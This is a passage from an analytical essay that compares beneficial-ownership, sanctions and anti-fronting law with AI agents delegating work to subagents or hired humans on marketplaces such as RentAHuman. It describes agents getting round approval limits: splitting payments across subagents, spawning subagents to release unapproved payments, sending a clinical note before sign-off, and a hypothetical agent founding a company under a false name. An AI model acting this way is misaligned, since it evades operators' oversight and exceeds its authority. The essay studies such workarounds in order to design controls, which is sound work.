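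This result is much less impressive than it looks. The researchers wrote the rules after they had finished labelling the listings, so they knew which ones the rules had to catch, and they tested the rules on those same listings. They say this order prevents circularity. It did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels, but two borderline cases became "abuse" only after a rule had flagged them and the researchers had looked again. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the count of false positives. A proper test would use listings from a later month, labelled by people who had never seen the rules.

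None of the seven rules is about gathering information, although that is the largest class of abuse. The rules still caught every such listing, so they must have matched something incidental, such as a low price or an outside contact address. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a listing to get past the rules. A filter that checks one listing at a time would not detect the divided job in the JURIST commentary, because each errand is harmless by itself. The platform would have to compare all the listings from one customer, which is difficult if the customer can use several identities.

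Other marketplaces publish rules about task content. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities such as phishing, generating referral traffic and collecting workers' personal details. Terac, which is also open to AI agents, lists the tasks it allows and prohibits in its *Opportunity Policy* (2026). As of early December 2026, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, had no such list and invited customers to "post anything".

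RentAHuman's visible checks mostly concern workers. The homepage advises customers to check a worker's verification before choosing one. When the Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary signed up, the platform told him that bounties were not available in his country. An agent can register with a name and an email address, although according to Pkg Stats it needs verification for some functions, such as creating additional keys.

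Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurate labels, limits on how fast an account can post, and human approval for risky listings. They also recommend that the agent's own software require a person's approval before the agent uses a marketplace for high-risk tasks. An operator can impose a similar control without waiting for RentAHuman, by making all hiring a reserved action or by not installing the hiring tool. This closes the easiest route, but an agent with a browser or an email account could still find a bookkeeper elsewhere.

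### How much hiring goes on

Sign-ups grew very fast at first. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports 130 people after the first night and more than 590,000 by mid-March. The figure in the July JURIST commentary was 776,000, and RentAHuman advertised 787,000 profiles in early December. If these numbers count the same thing, growth has nearly stopped.

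There was far less work than this suggests. Tani, the co-founder, told Becher in March that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or roughly one for every hundred people who had signed up. Becher also reports 11,300 active bounties, which may overstate the number of separate jobs. In February, the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places that Mehta and Deshkumar found in their 303 listings. If each place counts as a bounty, one listing with 500 places for people to follow a social-media account would count as 500 bounties.

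Customers had filled few of those places. Mehta and Deshkumar give the share as 0.8% in one part of their paper, but in another they count 295 filled places, which would make it 2.4%. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had no worker on record. To see how the process worked, one of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid.

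Reporters had similar experiences. Reece Rogers of WIRED offered to work for $5 an hour and got no inquiries, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for jobs himself. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials, and sent him ten messages within 24 hours when he hesitated. The man who released the lobster complained that he hadn't received his $270, but the agent's handlers told Wilkins it had been sent.

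Most of this evidence comes from the first two months of a new website, and things may have improved since. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, has a profile on its site, *RentAHuman*, that describes data collection for AI and robotics firms and a laundromat managed by AI. But the profile is the company's own account, and neither it nor the December homepage gives the number of jobs.

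The low volume is only partly reassuring, because an agent trying to get one supplier paid needs only one willing person. The median listing in the study drew 29 applications. In early February, Futurism found that a $40 job to collect a parcel from a San Francisco post office had attracted 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. With that many applicants, the delay was probably on the customer's side, and a more capable agent might have picked one of them.

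## Finding the person behind a chain of companies

A worker who takes a job from an agent on RentAHuman may be unable to find out whom the agent acts for. Banks and sanctions officials have the same difficulty with companies, and lawmakers have given them tests for identifying the person behind one. Most of these tests start from a list of shareholders. Ana is the only shareholder of her roofing company, so a useful test has to lead from her to Marek.

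### FATF's definition and the order of tests

FATF defines a beneficial owner as a person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. The definition also includes anyone with "ultimate effective control" over a company or a trust. A company can have several beneficial owners.

The definition doesn't set how much ownership is enough, so a bank works through a series of tests. It first looks for people with a controlling share. Countries may set a threshold for this, but no higher than 25%. If nobody reaches the threshold, or the bank doubts that those who do are really in charge, it looks for people who control the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it records the person who holds a senior management post, though this doesn't make that person a beneficial owner.

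Thresholds can give odd results. With a 20% threshold, a company with five equal shareholders has five beneficial owners, but one with six has none. A bank may also stop looking once it has found a large shareholder. Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, thinks this has happened widely, and argues in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that many registers have narrowed "ownership or control" to "controlling ownership". If Paul owns 30% of a company and Mary owns 70%, both pass a 25% test, although Mary can outvote Paul every time.

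The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation drops the fixed order. It requires a search for control by other means whether or not anyone has a large enough share (Springlex, *Article 51 Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities*, 2024). The regulation applies from July 10, 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*.

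### One chain under four rules

Suppose a person, X, owns 60% of company A. A owns 50% of company B, and B owns 60% of company C. Whether X counts as an owner of C depends on the country and the purpose.

Under the EU regulation, a person's stake in a company is calculated by multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results. A person with a total stake of 25% or more is a beneficial owner (Better Regulation, *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest*, 2024). X's stake in C is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18%, which is below the threshold. If X also owned 10% of C directly, the total of 28% would meet it.

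X might still count as a beneficial owner of C under a further rule in the regulation, which covers chains that combine ownership at one level with control at another (Better Regulation, *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure*, 2024). X has a 30% stake in B, and B controls C.

According to Deloitte Legal, German practice under the older EU directive requires an owner to have more than 50%, or comparable control, at each level of the structure, and does not allow multiplying percentages. A holds exactly half of B, so the chain stops there. The directive was unclear enough that someone asked the European Banking Authority which method to use.

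UK law also requires an unbroken chain. White & Case's *People with significant control* explains that interests held through companies without a majority link don't count. Under the Companies Act's rules on shares or rights held "indirectly", X holds B's shares in C only if X has a majority stake in A and A has a majority stake in B. A has only half of the votes in B, which is not a majority, so X's holding in C is zero unless A controls B in some other way. If A bought one more voting share in B, X's holding would rise to 60%, because X would then count as holding all of B's shares in C.

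The US Treasury's 50 percent rule is instead used to determine which companies fall under sanctions along with their owners. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, summarised it in the Federal Register (2025), a company generally counts as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. Suppose X is under sanctions and owns 60% of A, which owns 50% of B, which owns 60% of C. X's stake blocks A, so A's stake blocks B, and B's stake blocks C. Multiplying the stakes would give X only 18% of C, but the rule doesn't use that figure.

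X could try to hide by splitting the 60% stake in A among three nominees, who each hold 20%, vote as X tells them and pass the dividends on to X. The table shows what someone would conclude from the recorded shareholdings alone.

| Rule | X holds 60% of A openly | Three nominees hold 20% of A each |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation: multiply, 25% or more | 18% of C, too little, though the rule on mixed chains may apply | 6% of C each |
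| German practice: more than half at each level | Chain stops at B | Chain stops at A |
| UK: unbroken chain of majority stakes | Chain stops at B | Chain stops at A |
| US Treasury: half or more, company by company | A, B and C blocked | Nothing blocked |

None of the nominees reaches 25% of A, the company at the top, but the arrangement doesn't change beneficial ownership. FATF treats a holding through nominees as an indirect holding, and under its definition, holding shares as a nominee never makes someone the beneficial owner. An official who knew about the three nominees would add their stakes together and get the results in the middle column. But the official has only the register, and nothing on it connects the three names or shows that they all take instructions from X.

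Lowering the threshold would not help much. KG Legal, a law firm, notes that the EU may lower it to 15% for high-risk sectors. X's 18% of C would then count, but X could respond by using five nominees who hold 12% each. Knobel would abolish the threshold and register anyone with a single share, as four countries, including Argentina and Saudi Arabia, had done by 2020. This would give investigators more people to question, but the register would still name the nominees, not X.

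FATF therefore also requires countries to make nominees disclose whom they act for, license them, or ban them. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks loose on solutions* (2022), a response to a FATF consultation, objected to a draft footnote that would have exempted nominees with stakes below the threshold. The objection seems right, because a careful X would give each nominee a stake below the threshold. How often anyone checks that declared owners are the true ones is a separate problem.

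### The control test and the grandfather rule

The Philippines has two rival methods for counting foreign ownership. Its constitution reserves mining, among other things, for citizens and for companies in which citizens own at least 60% of the capital. Suppose citizens own 60% of a holding company and foreigners own 40%. The holding company owns 60% of a mining company, and foreigners own the other 40% directly.

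Under the control test, a company that is at least 60% Filipino-owned counts as wholly Filipino. The holding company's entire stake therefore counts as Filipino, and the mining company just qualifies. The grandfather rule instead multiplies the ownership shares at each level. Filipinos then own 60% of 60%, or 36%, of the mining company, so it does not qualify.

In *Narra Nickel Mining v. Redmont* (2014, upheld in 2015), the Philippine Supreme Court kept the control test as the normal method and allowed the grandfather rule where there is doubt about who really owns a company. In that case, a Filipino shareholder had paid nothing for its shares, while a Canadian company had put up nearly all the money.

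The control test and the US Treasury's rule both assess ownership one company at a time and ignore dilution, but with opposite effects. Under the Treasury's rule, the bar on a sanctioned owner applies in full to each company down the chain, so extra layers don't help an owner who keeps at least half of each one. Under the control test, a company that qualifies as Filipino counts as fully Filipino when it owns shares in another, so each extra layer lets foreigners own a larger part of a company that still qualifies.

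### The Affiliates Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that may not receive certain American goods without a licence. Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new company abroad and buy through that. Once BIS listed the new company, the original could set up another. A ban on one running agent has the same weakness, and starting another agent takes only seconds.

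The Affiliates Rule, effective September 29, 2025, followed the Treasury's method and extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. In BIS's example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C. Their combined 50% makes C restricted. Because C owns half of company D, D is restricted too. If C's owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

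The rule also covers exporters who know that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't determine how much. They must find out the size of the stake, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. A significant minority stake or a shared board member is a warning sign that calls for more checks. Exporters are strictly liable, so an honest mistake about ownership is no defence. BIS conceded that checking would take more effort, since the public list would no longer name every restricted company.

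The United States suspended the rule after six weeks, on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. The suspension covered companies from every country, not only Chinese ones, and the rule was to return automatically on November 10, 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice filed on November 5, extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. China then extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of early December 2026, legally distinct subsidiaries therefore remain outside the Entity List restrictions unless BIS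 lists them by name.

We can learn little from this history about whether the rule works. It was in force for only six weeks, a temporary licence exempted many transactions, and the suspension resulted from trade talks. BIS has not abandoned tracing owners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule on data centres that sell remote use of advanced chips. The rule can require a licence if the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. That test doesn't depend on ownership percentages, but somebody still has to identify the parent.

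### Control without shares

Some companies have no shares to count. FATF gives the examples of British companies limited by guarantee and American non-stock companies, and reports that some service providers have marketed companies without shares as a way to defeat disclosure rules. In a company with shares, a small shareholder may have extra votes, a lender may dictate decisions through the terms of a loan, and someone else may have the power to appoint most of the managers.

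Knobel's clearest example comes from China, which restricts foreign ownership in industries such as internet platforms and telecommunications. Chinese citizens own the company that runs the restricted business, and foreign investors own a second Chinese company in an unrestricted line of work. Under contracts between the two, the second company lends the first money and takes its assets as security. The second company also gets an option to buy the first at a fixed price and a power of attorney to vote its owners' shares. It becomes the first company's exclusive supplier of services, for which the first can pay out all of its pre-tax income. The foreign investors therefore control the votes and receive the profits without owning any shares in the first company, so any calculation based on shares puts their stake at zero.

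General tests of control can reach such cases. Under the UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of significant influence or control over companies*, a person with "significant influence or control" counts even without holding more than 25% of the shares or votes. The EU's definition, in Springlex's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024), is based on the ability to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions. These tests use the right criterion, but somebody has to judge whether it is met, from evidence that may not be written down. FATF accepts that informal control is harder to detect and matters less in the routine work of registers.

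Even good evidence of control can be ambiguous. Knobel cites a Jersey case about a trust that Sheikh Fahad had set up. The trustees had granted every request he made, but the court held that he had not kept control, because they could have considered each request in good faith and found it reasonable. A subagent that always does what the lead agent asks would raise a similar doubt about whether the lead agent controls it, though few people would expect the subagent to have weighed each request.

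### Companies that own each other

In a circular structure, no person appears in the chain. In Knobel's example, John sets up company A, which sets up and owns company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B, so each company owns the other.

Multiplication fails abruptly when John transfers his last share of A. Suppose he first transfers 90% of A to B and keeps 10%. He owns that 10% directly. Since A owns all of B and B owns 90% of A, he also owns 90% of that 10% through the loop, then 90% of that, and so on. The series 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … adds up to 1, so he owns 100% of A. The total would still be 100% if he kept only one share. When he transfers that share too, every term becomes zero and so does the total, although the same people still run the companies.

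A bank can still find John by applying FATF's next test, because he manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the main decisions. The bank has to see the whole structure to notice that it needs this test, which is one reason Knobel wants registers to hold the full chain and not just the final name.

### Knobel's four cases of AI in companies

Knobel compares circular ownership to a company run by AI, which may also have no human in its ownership chain. His 2025 paper for the Tax Justice Network, *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, distinguishes four cases.

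In the two mildest cases, a person remains in control. The person may use AI to invent a false identity and register a company under it, which is much like using a nominee, except that the nominee doesn't exist. Or the person may use AI to register companies in bulk, which Knobel compares to the existing trade in shelf companies, which people set up in advance and sell later. He thinks both practices need checks but create no wholly new kind of problem.

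In the other two cases, AI controls the company. Either a person registers it and leaves every decision to AI, or AI registers it as well. By AI, Knobel means systems that make decisions their developers can't predict or control. He excludes software that follows fixed orders, such as buying gold below a certain price, because whoever wrote those orders still controls the company. Knobel thinks a founder who pays for an AI system but has no technical knowledge would have no real influence over what the company does. The law could still treat the founder as the beneficial owner because of the shares. But if somebody asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to set up a company, that person may not have any shares either.

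Knobel may be giving up on control too early. A founder who can stop the system, replace it or close its bank account has considerable power over the company, even without understanding any particular decision. FATF counts the power to appoint most of a company's senior management as a possible form of control, even if the person who holds it doesn't follow the managers' work. The founder has less power only if the AI alone has the accounts and passwords.

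The person who asked for money may also fall under the part of FATF's definition about transactions on someone's behalf, which doesn't require them to own shares. But that part would cover the agent's bank transfers more readily than the company itself, and it depends on whether the person's request included setting up a company.

Knobel proposes counting people who benefit from a company as its beneficial owners. The Tax Justice Network had already asked FATF to include anyone who "obtains or may obtain a benefit" from a company, in its *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022). Colombia already takes account of benefits such as the right to dividends. Knobel reasons that people who create AI-run companies will probably want the profits, so registers should collect information on bank accounts, dividends and other payments. At least one person could then be liable for harm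 the company causes.

### An agent that benefits nobody

This works well when a person ends up with the money. It would lead from Ana's company to Marek, and from an AI-run trading company to the user who withdraws its profits. *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), also by Knobel, describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell the shoe to confirm that it is appealing, so it sets up a company under a false name and opens an account.

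Suppose the user never learns of the company and the profits stay in the account. Nobody benefits under a narrow test that counts only dividends and withdrawals. A broad test would include the factory, which gets orders, and the customers, who get shoes, though none of them started the company or could close it. The user could count as someone who "may obtain a benefit", since he could discover the account and claim the money, but until he did, he would be liable for a company he neither knew about nor profited from.

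The shoe company is hypothetical, and Knobel gives no real example of a company without humans. But agents already exceed their authority without benefiting anyone. In the MasDrift run with the cardiology note, the workers sent the note before the clinician had signed it, and nobody stood to gain. Searching for a beneficiary there would reveal nothing useful, and might wrongly make the referring doctor who received the note look suspect.

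Knobel also proposes that every company have at least one person who is liable for it, regardless of who benefits from the company. Even a circular ownership structure would then include a person. Ideally, the liable person would live in the country and prove their identity in person. Officials would check again whenever the company changed hands.

But an agent could pay someone to be that human, as Knobel recognises when he mentions an agent hiring a nominee. FATF reports that people in financial hardship already take money to sign for bogus companies. A marketplace like RentAHuman would make such people easier to find. Knobel suggests also having a licensed professional confirm that a human is present, since the professional would have a licence to lose. This would help against invented people, but a real person with no money and no knowledge of the business would pass the check and be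 of little use to anyone the company had harmed.

### Tests that could carry over to agents

Agents have no shares, so it makes little sense to apply ownership thresholds to them or to multiply percentages along a chain to find a manager's share of a subagent's action. The company-by-company method is more useful. If a restricted agent hands work to a subagent, the full restriction can pass down through any number of handoffs. Eligibility should not pass down in the same way, because a chain of agents would then have the same defect as the Philippine control test. A subagent that combines work from two agents with different limits would follow the stricter limit on each point, by analogy with BIS's rule for mixed owners.

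An agent could use subagents the way X used the three nominees. Suppose an agent may pay up to $10,000 without approval, and it gives three subagents $8,000 each to pay to the same supplier. Each payment is within the limit, but together they come to $24,000. The remedy is again to add up everything that traces back to the same instruction. This should be easier with subagents than with nominees, because the instruction is a written message that the operator's software can keep. If the agent hires three freelancers instead, the connection may be visible only to the agent and the marketplace.

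Instructions are therefore the best starting point for finding the person behind an agent, but FATF's definition of a nominee would need to change to fit agents. It covers people who routinely act on someone's instructions, and FATF says it usually excludes one-off delegations. Most handoffs between agents are one-off. The part of the beneficial-owner definition about transactions fits these handoffs better because it applies even to a single payment.

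If the instructions are missing or disputed, an investigator could look at resources, as a bank does with John, and find out who pays for the model, who holds the account it runs on and who can revoke its login to the payment system. These facts are usually easier to establish than influence over a company, but they may identify only the operator. In the purchasing officer's case, the operator is an employer who knew nothing about the arrangement with the cousin.

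Results can then help to identify the officer, because the payment went to a firm that his cousin owns. FATF treats a person's enjoyment of a company's assets as a possible reason to investigate further when that person is able to exercise control. Results deserve about the same weight with agents. The suppliers in the original example were paid early, but that doesn't mean any of them arranged it.

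If these steps don't identify whom an agent is acting for, the Affiliates Rule suggests that the other party should not proceed until it finds out. A bank, for example, could refuse the payment. FATF's fallback suggests also recording a responsible person at the operator before the agent starts work. Like the senior manager in a bank's files, that person would be someone to contact, but the record would not establish who had ordered the payment.

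## Telling a front from a genuine delegate

Suppose the city finds out that Marek is involved in his sister Ana's roofing company. Ana can reply that she runs it herself, and that her brother only lent her money and gives her advice. Many honest firms start that way. The city now has to decide whether Ana is a front or a real owner with a helpful brother, and it can't tell that from an ownership chart.

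Laws against fronting follow the same pattern in quite different fields. A rule bars some people from doing something, or reserves a benefit for those who meet certain conditions. An eligible person or company then appears in the paperwork in place of an ineligible one. Officials respond with a test based on how the arrangement works in practice rather than on the paperwork.

### Buying a gun for somebody else

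American federal law bars felons, fugitives and several other groups from having guns, so a licensed dealer must inspect a customer's photo ID and run a background check before a sale. A barred person may try to avoid the check by sending a straw buyer with a clean record.

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abramski v. United States* (2014), concerned two men who could both have bought the gun legally. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle because he thought he could get a police discount. The uncle sent him a $400 cheque with the name of the gun on the memo line. Abramski then bought the pistol and stated on the dealer's form that he was the actual buyer, although the form said that a person buying on someone else's behalf is not the actual buyer. He gave the gun to his uncle and kept a receipt, which federal agents found while searching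 his home over a different crime.

The Court voted five to four to uphold Abramski's conviction for false statements. The majority held that a dealer sells a gun to whoever has arranged beforehand to pay for it, take possession of it and use it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the dealer would check the wrong person, and police tracing a gun from a crime scene would find only a go-between. In one earlier case, the go-between knew the real buyer only as "El Mano". It made no difference that Abramski's uncle would have passed the check, because finding that out was the dealer's job.

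In 2022, Congress made straw purchasing a separate offence. Straw buyers had been prosecuted for false statements, which had come to look like mere paperwork violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2022). Under the U.S. Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023), the buyer must know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the other person is barred from having a gun, plans to use it in a serious crime, or will pass it to someone who is barred or has such plans. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the buyer has reason to believe the gun will be used in such a crime. This offence would not have covered Abramski, since his uncle was an eligible buyer with no known criminal plans. The false-statement offence still covers buyers like him. ATF (2026), the federal firearms bureau, counts people as straw buyers even if they are buying for someone who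 just doesn't want their name on the purchase.

ATF's *Don't Lie for the Other Guy* lists warning signs for dealers. One person may choose the gun while another pays, or the buyer may seem unfamiliar with the gun, take directions from a companion or hesitate over the form. Other signs appear only in the records. *Trafficking Spotlight* (O'Donnell, 2026), an article for a gun-control group based on court papers, describes an Oregon shop that sold at least 146 guns to five people in just over a year. The buyers often gave the same address and frequently bought several guns at a time, in cash, soon after the shop restocked. One of them spent more than $56,000 on 91 guns. An ATF inspector noticed the pattern during a routine visit.

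Between 2017 and 2021, straw buyers featured in 39.5% of the trafficking investigations in which agents identified a source of the guns, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *On Fourth Anniversary of Bipartisan Gun Safety Law's Passage* (2026) cites Justice Department data showing that prosecutors had charged 1,065 people under the 2022 trafficking law and convicted more than 320 by March 31, 2026. The department had counted 525 defendants after about two years, so the pace of charging has hardly changed if the two counts cover the same offences.

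In June 2026, straw purchasing was the lead charge against 5 defendants in the federal district courts and gun trafficking was the lead charge against 18, according to TRAC's *Weapons Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026). Another 531 faced a lead charge under the older section that Abramski broke. That section also covers felons caught with guns, so most of these defendants may not be straw buyers, and the total number who are is unclear.

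### Fronting in South Africa

South Africa's empowerment law sets up a system for rating companies, partly on black ownership and management. It doesn't bar anyone from business, but public bodies use the ratings when they award contracts and licences. A company that wants a better rating than it has earned may appoint a black shareholder or director in name only.

South Africa's *Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act, 2003*, as amended in 2013, defines a fronting practice as any conduct that directly or indirectly undermines the law's aims. A company is fronting, for example, if it discourages its black appointees from taking a real part in the core business, or gives a black person a title without the economic benefits that normally come with it. It is also fronting if the benefits of its empowerment rating don't reach black people in the proportions set out in its own documents, or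 if it improves that rating through a deal with a firm that probably can't survive on its resources, has little choice of customers or suppliers, or didn't negotiate fair terms.

Investigators therefore compare what people hold on paper with what they do and receive. In one case described by the law firm Werksmans, the commission that oversees the law found that a company's shareholder agreement did not show that its black owners had control matching their 45% stake. South African procurement rules have also limited how much work a winning bidder can pass on. Under one version Werksmans describes, a bidder could pass no more than 25% of a contract's value to a firm with a lower rating, with an exception for very small firms.

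In South Africa, anyone who knowingly takes part in fronting commits an offence, and "knowingly" covers people who should have known or should have investigated. The penalties include up to ten years in prison for a person and a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover for a company, according to the government's *Trade, Industry and Competition on cases of fronting*. Public bodies can also cancel a contract that a company won by knowingly giving false information about its rating.

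Few cases have got that far. The commission can't punish anyone itself, so it has to refer cases to prosecutors or the police. In 2020, the South African Government reported that the commission had received over 800 cases since 2016, finalised about 386 and referred seven. By March 2026 there were 60 referred cases, and the commissioner complained that they were "just sitting there", according to The Mercury's *Fronting is economic sabotage* (2026). So a company may have more to fear from losing a contract than from prosecution.

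### Lending a name in the Philippines

In the Philippines, a "dummy" is a citizen who lets a foreigner use his name to get around the citizenship and ownership rules for mining and other reserved rights. Under the amended *Anti-Dummy Law* (1936), as reproduced by the Philippine SEC, both the dummy and the foreigner who profits face 5 to 15 years in prison and a fine of at least the value of the right.

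A company with a reserved right can meet the ownership percentages and still break the law if it lets unqualified people use that right or intervene in its management or control, according to Jur.ph's *Amending C.A. No. 108, as Amended (Anti-Dummy Law)*. Faking the required citizen-owned capital is also an offence, as the Asian Development Bank's *Anti-Dummy Law, Commonwealth Act No. 108, as Amended (Philippines)* notes. Investigators can therefore look at who runs the company, whose money is in it and who takes the profits.

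A ban on intervening in management could easily apply to a foreigner who lawfully owns 40% of a company and wants a say in how it is run. The Philippines' *Presidential Decree No. 715* (1975) avoids this by allowing foreigners to sit on the board in proportion to their permitted share.

The law also gives dummies a reason to confess. Under *Commonwealth Act No. 108* (1936), as published by Lawphil, a dummy who reports a violation on his own initiative and helps to convict those who profited escapes punishment and receives 25% of the fine. The reward makes sense because the dummy usually has evidence that officials lack. An operator could offer a similar reward to a freelancer who reports an agent's suspicious request. A subagent has no use for a reward, but the operator could instruct it to report such requests.

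### Adding a participant to an American contract

State and local agencies that receive federal transport money set goals for how much of the work goes to disadvantaged business enterprises. These are small firms that officials have certified as owned and controlled by socially and economically disadvantaged people. A main contractor can count what it pays such a firm towards the goal, so it may be tempted to send money through a certified firm while an uncertified firm does the work.

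The payment counts only if the certified firm performs a "commercially useful function". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a firm that supplies materials must negotiate the price, decide on quality and quantity, order the materials and pay for them. Officials also consider how much work the firm subcontracts, industry norms and whether the firm's pay matches the work it does. A firm fails the test if it is merely an "extra participant" through which money passes for the sake of appearances, according to the text that PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transport department, uses in training.

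The main contractor then can't count the money towards its goal. Fraud charges may follow if somebody lied, but officials don't have to prove a lie to refuse the credit. They only need to show what the firm did, which is much easier than proving what two people privately agreed.

### Three questions about an intermediary

In all four fields, investigators try to find out who decided, who paid and bore the risk, and who received the result. The table lists answers that suggest a front.

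| Field | Who decided | Who paid and bore the risk | Who received the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gun sales | A companion chose the gun or coached the buyer | The money came from somebody else | Somebody else took the gun, as agreed beforehand |
| South African empowerment | Black appointees had no real part in the core business | The partner firm could not survive on its own resources | Black people did not get the agreed share of the benefits |
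| Philippine reserved businesses | Foreigners ran the company beyond their permitted role | The citizens' capital was fake | A foreigner took the profits |
| US transport contracts | Another firm set the price, quality and quantity | Another firm paid for the materials | The money passed through to another firm |

None of these answers proves much by itself. The questions help to establish whose act it was, but not whether that person was allowed to do it. For example, a lawyer who buys a house for a client spends the client's money and hands over the keys, and that is fine if the client is allowed to buy a house.

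### The subagent and the accountant

In the supplier-payment example, the agent may not issue payments before the manager approves. Suppose the agent starts a subagent and tells it to issue every payment in the batch. Or suppose it sends the batch to an independent accountant who already works for the company. She compares the invoices with the purchase orders and delivery records, and she may refuse to pay.

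The company's money goes to the suppliers in both cases, so asking who paid and who received the result doesn't distinguish a front from a genuine delegate. Even an honest delegate usually spends the principal's money and passes on what it buys. The important difference is who decided. The first agent has already settled whom to pay, how much and when, so the subagent has nothing left to decide. It makes sense to treat the payment as the first agent's own act and apply the bar as if that agent had called the payment function.

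The accountant is a genuine delegate because she makes her own decision and bears some risk, since she could lose the client or her licence if she approved a false invoice. But this doesn't mean she had authority to pay. The manager may be satisfied if he only wanted somebody independent to check the batch. But if he was holding the payments back until a loan arrived, she would not have learned that from the invoices, however carefully she reviewed them.

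*Abramski* supports treating her payment as unauthorised even if the manager would have approved it. The uncle was eligible, but the dealer never got to check him. Similarly, a batch of good invoices is unapproved until the manager has looked at it or allowed somebody else to.

The two intermediaries differ in whether they check what they approve, not in whether they are human. An accountant who releases any batch for $40 without opening it is acting as a front. A subagent told to examine the records and refuse a bad batch is closer to the careful accountant, but it may run on the same model as the agent that called it and see only the documents that agent chose to send. The compliance worker in MasDrift made little difference.

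An operator can test a reviewing subagent by putting faulty invoices into trial batches and counting how many it refuses. If it refuses none, it is only an extra participant. The operator should also check what happens after a refusal, because the first agent still controls the decision if it can keep starting new reviewers until one agrees.

### Real work, ignorance and intent

A front can do a lot of real work. Ana's company may lay every tile on the school roof while Marek makes all the decisions. Under the South African and American rules, officials therefore judge whether the work and control match the status or the pay. This is a matter of degree, and reasonable officials will disagree about it.

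With agents, the amount of work done is an especially poor guide to whether the delegate is genuine. A subagent might correct two account numbers, convert a currency and format the payment file, then release the money because its brief told it to. It did nearly all the work, but the first agent decided to pay. An operator should therefore ask only who decided on the reserved action.

Some fronts don't know that they are fronts. ATF acknowledges that some straw buyers don't realise the purchase is illegal, and warns that it is a crime regardless of intent. That warning oversimplifies the 2022 offence, which requires the buyer to have at least reasonable cause to suspect the other person. The false-statement offence is broader, because a buyer who lies about who the gun is for can commit it without knowing anything about that person's record. In South Africa, the commission has also found ownership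 schemes with participants who didn't exist, so there was nobody to question.

Subagents probably don't usually know the limits that apply to a task. The workers that sent the cardiology note in MasDrift had never seen the limit. A test based on what they knew would clear them but wouldn't prevent another such note. The American contracting test avoids this problem because it depends on what the intermediary did.

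Other tests depend on intent, which is hard to prove. An uncle ends up with the same gun whether he received it as a gift or sent the money for it, and the difference is an earlier agreement. Abramski's agreement left a cheque and a receipt, but investigators found the receipt only because they were looking into something else. Two people who talk in person and pay cash leave much less evidence. AI agents usually leave written briefs, but a brief such as "complete the supplier batch" is consistent with both a deliberate workaround and a careless summary.

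Honest delegation can also look like fronting from outside. A subagent that releases a batch the manager approved makes the same call to the payment system as one that releases an unapproved batch. Patterns in the records may not help either. Five people who share an address and keep buying the same guns in cash are suspicious, but fifty subagents that share an account and make nearly identical payments may just be making routine supplier payments.

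### The case against over-enforcement

Four of the U.S. Supreme Court's nine justices thought Abramski had committed no crime. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for them that if he gave his son $10 to buy milk and eggs, nobody would say the store had sold the groceries to him rather than to his son. The government accepts that a person can buy a gun to give as a gift, resell or raffle off, even though somebody else will soon own it. Scalia suggested that Congress may have wanted a rule that was easy to apply at the counter. He also pointed out that the firearms bureau had read the law more narrowly for about 25 years, and argued that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

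The majority seems right that a background check on a hired stranger is worth very little. But Scalia had a point about fair warning, because a customer can easily tell whether he is the person at the counter, while the real nature of an arrangement may be disputed for years. When the justices asked about harder cases, the government's lawyer could only answer that they would depend on the facts.

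The South African definition has the same weakness. SERR Synergy's *Making sense of B-BBEE Codes And Fronting Practices* calls it "very broad, vague and ambiguous". The consultancy advises companies on these rules, so it isn't a neutral critic, but it is hard to be sure you are obeying a ban on anything that "indirectly" frustrates a law's aims. Officials who fail to report fronting face a fine or up to 12 months in jail, and Werksmans expects procurement managers to hesitate to accept a sworn statement without further proof. The extra paperwork probably burdens small black-owned firms most, though the law is meant to help them.

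Treating every handoff between agents as a possible front would also waste effort, because most handoffs involve no reserved action. It seems better to apply the three questions only to reserved actions and to state in advance what subagents may do freely, much as the Philippine decree did for foreign directors. In the payment case, subagents could gather records, check invoices and draft the batch without asking anyone, and only the release would need the manager.

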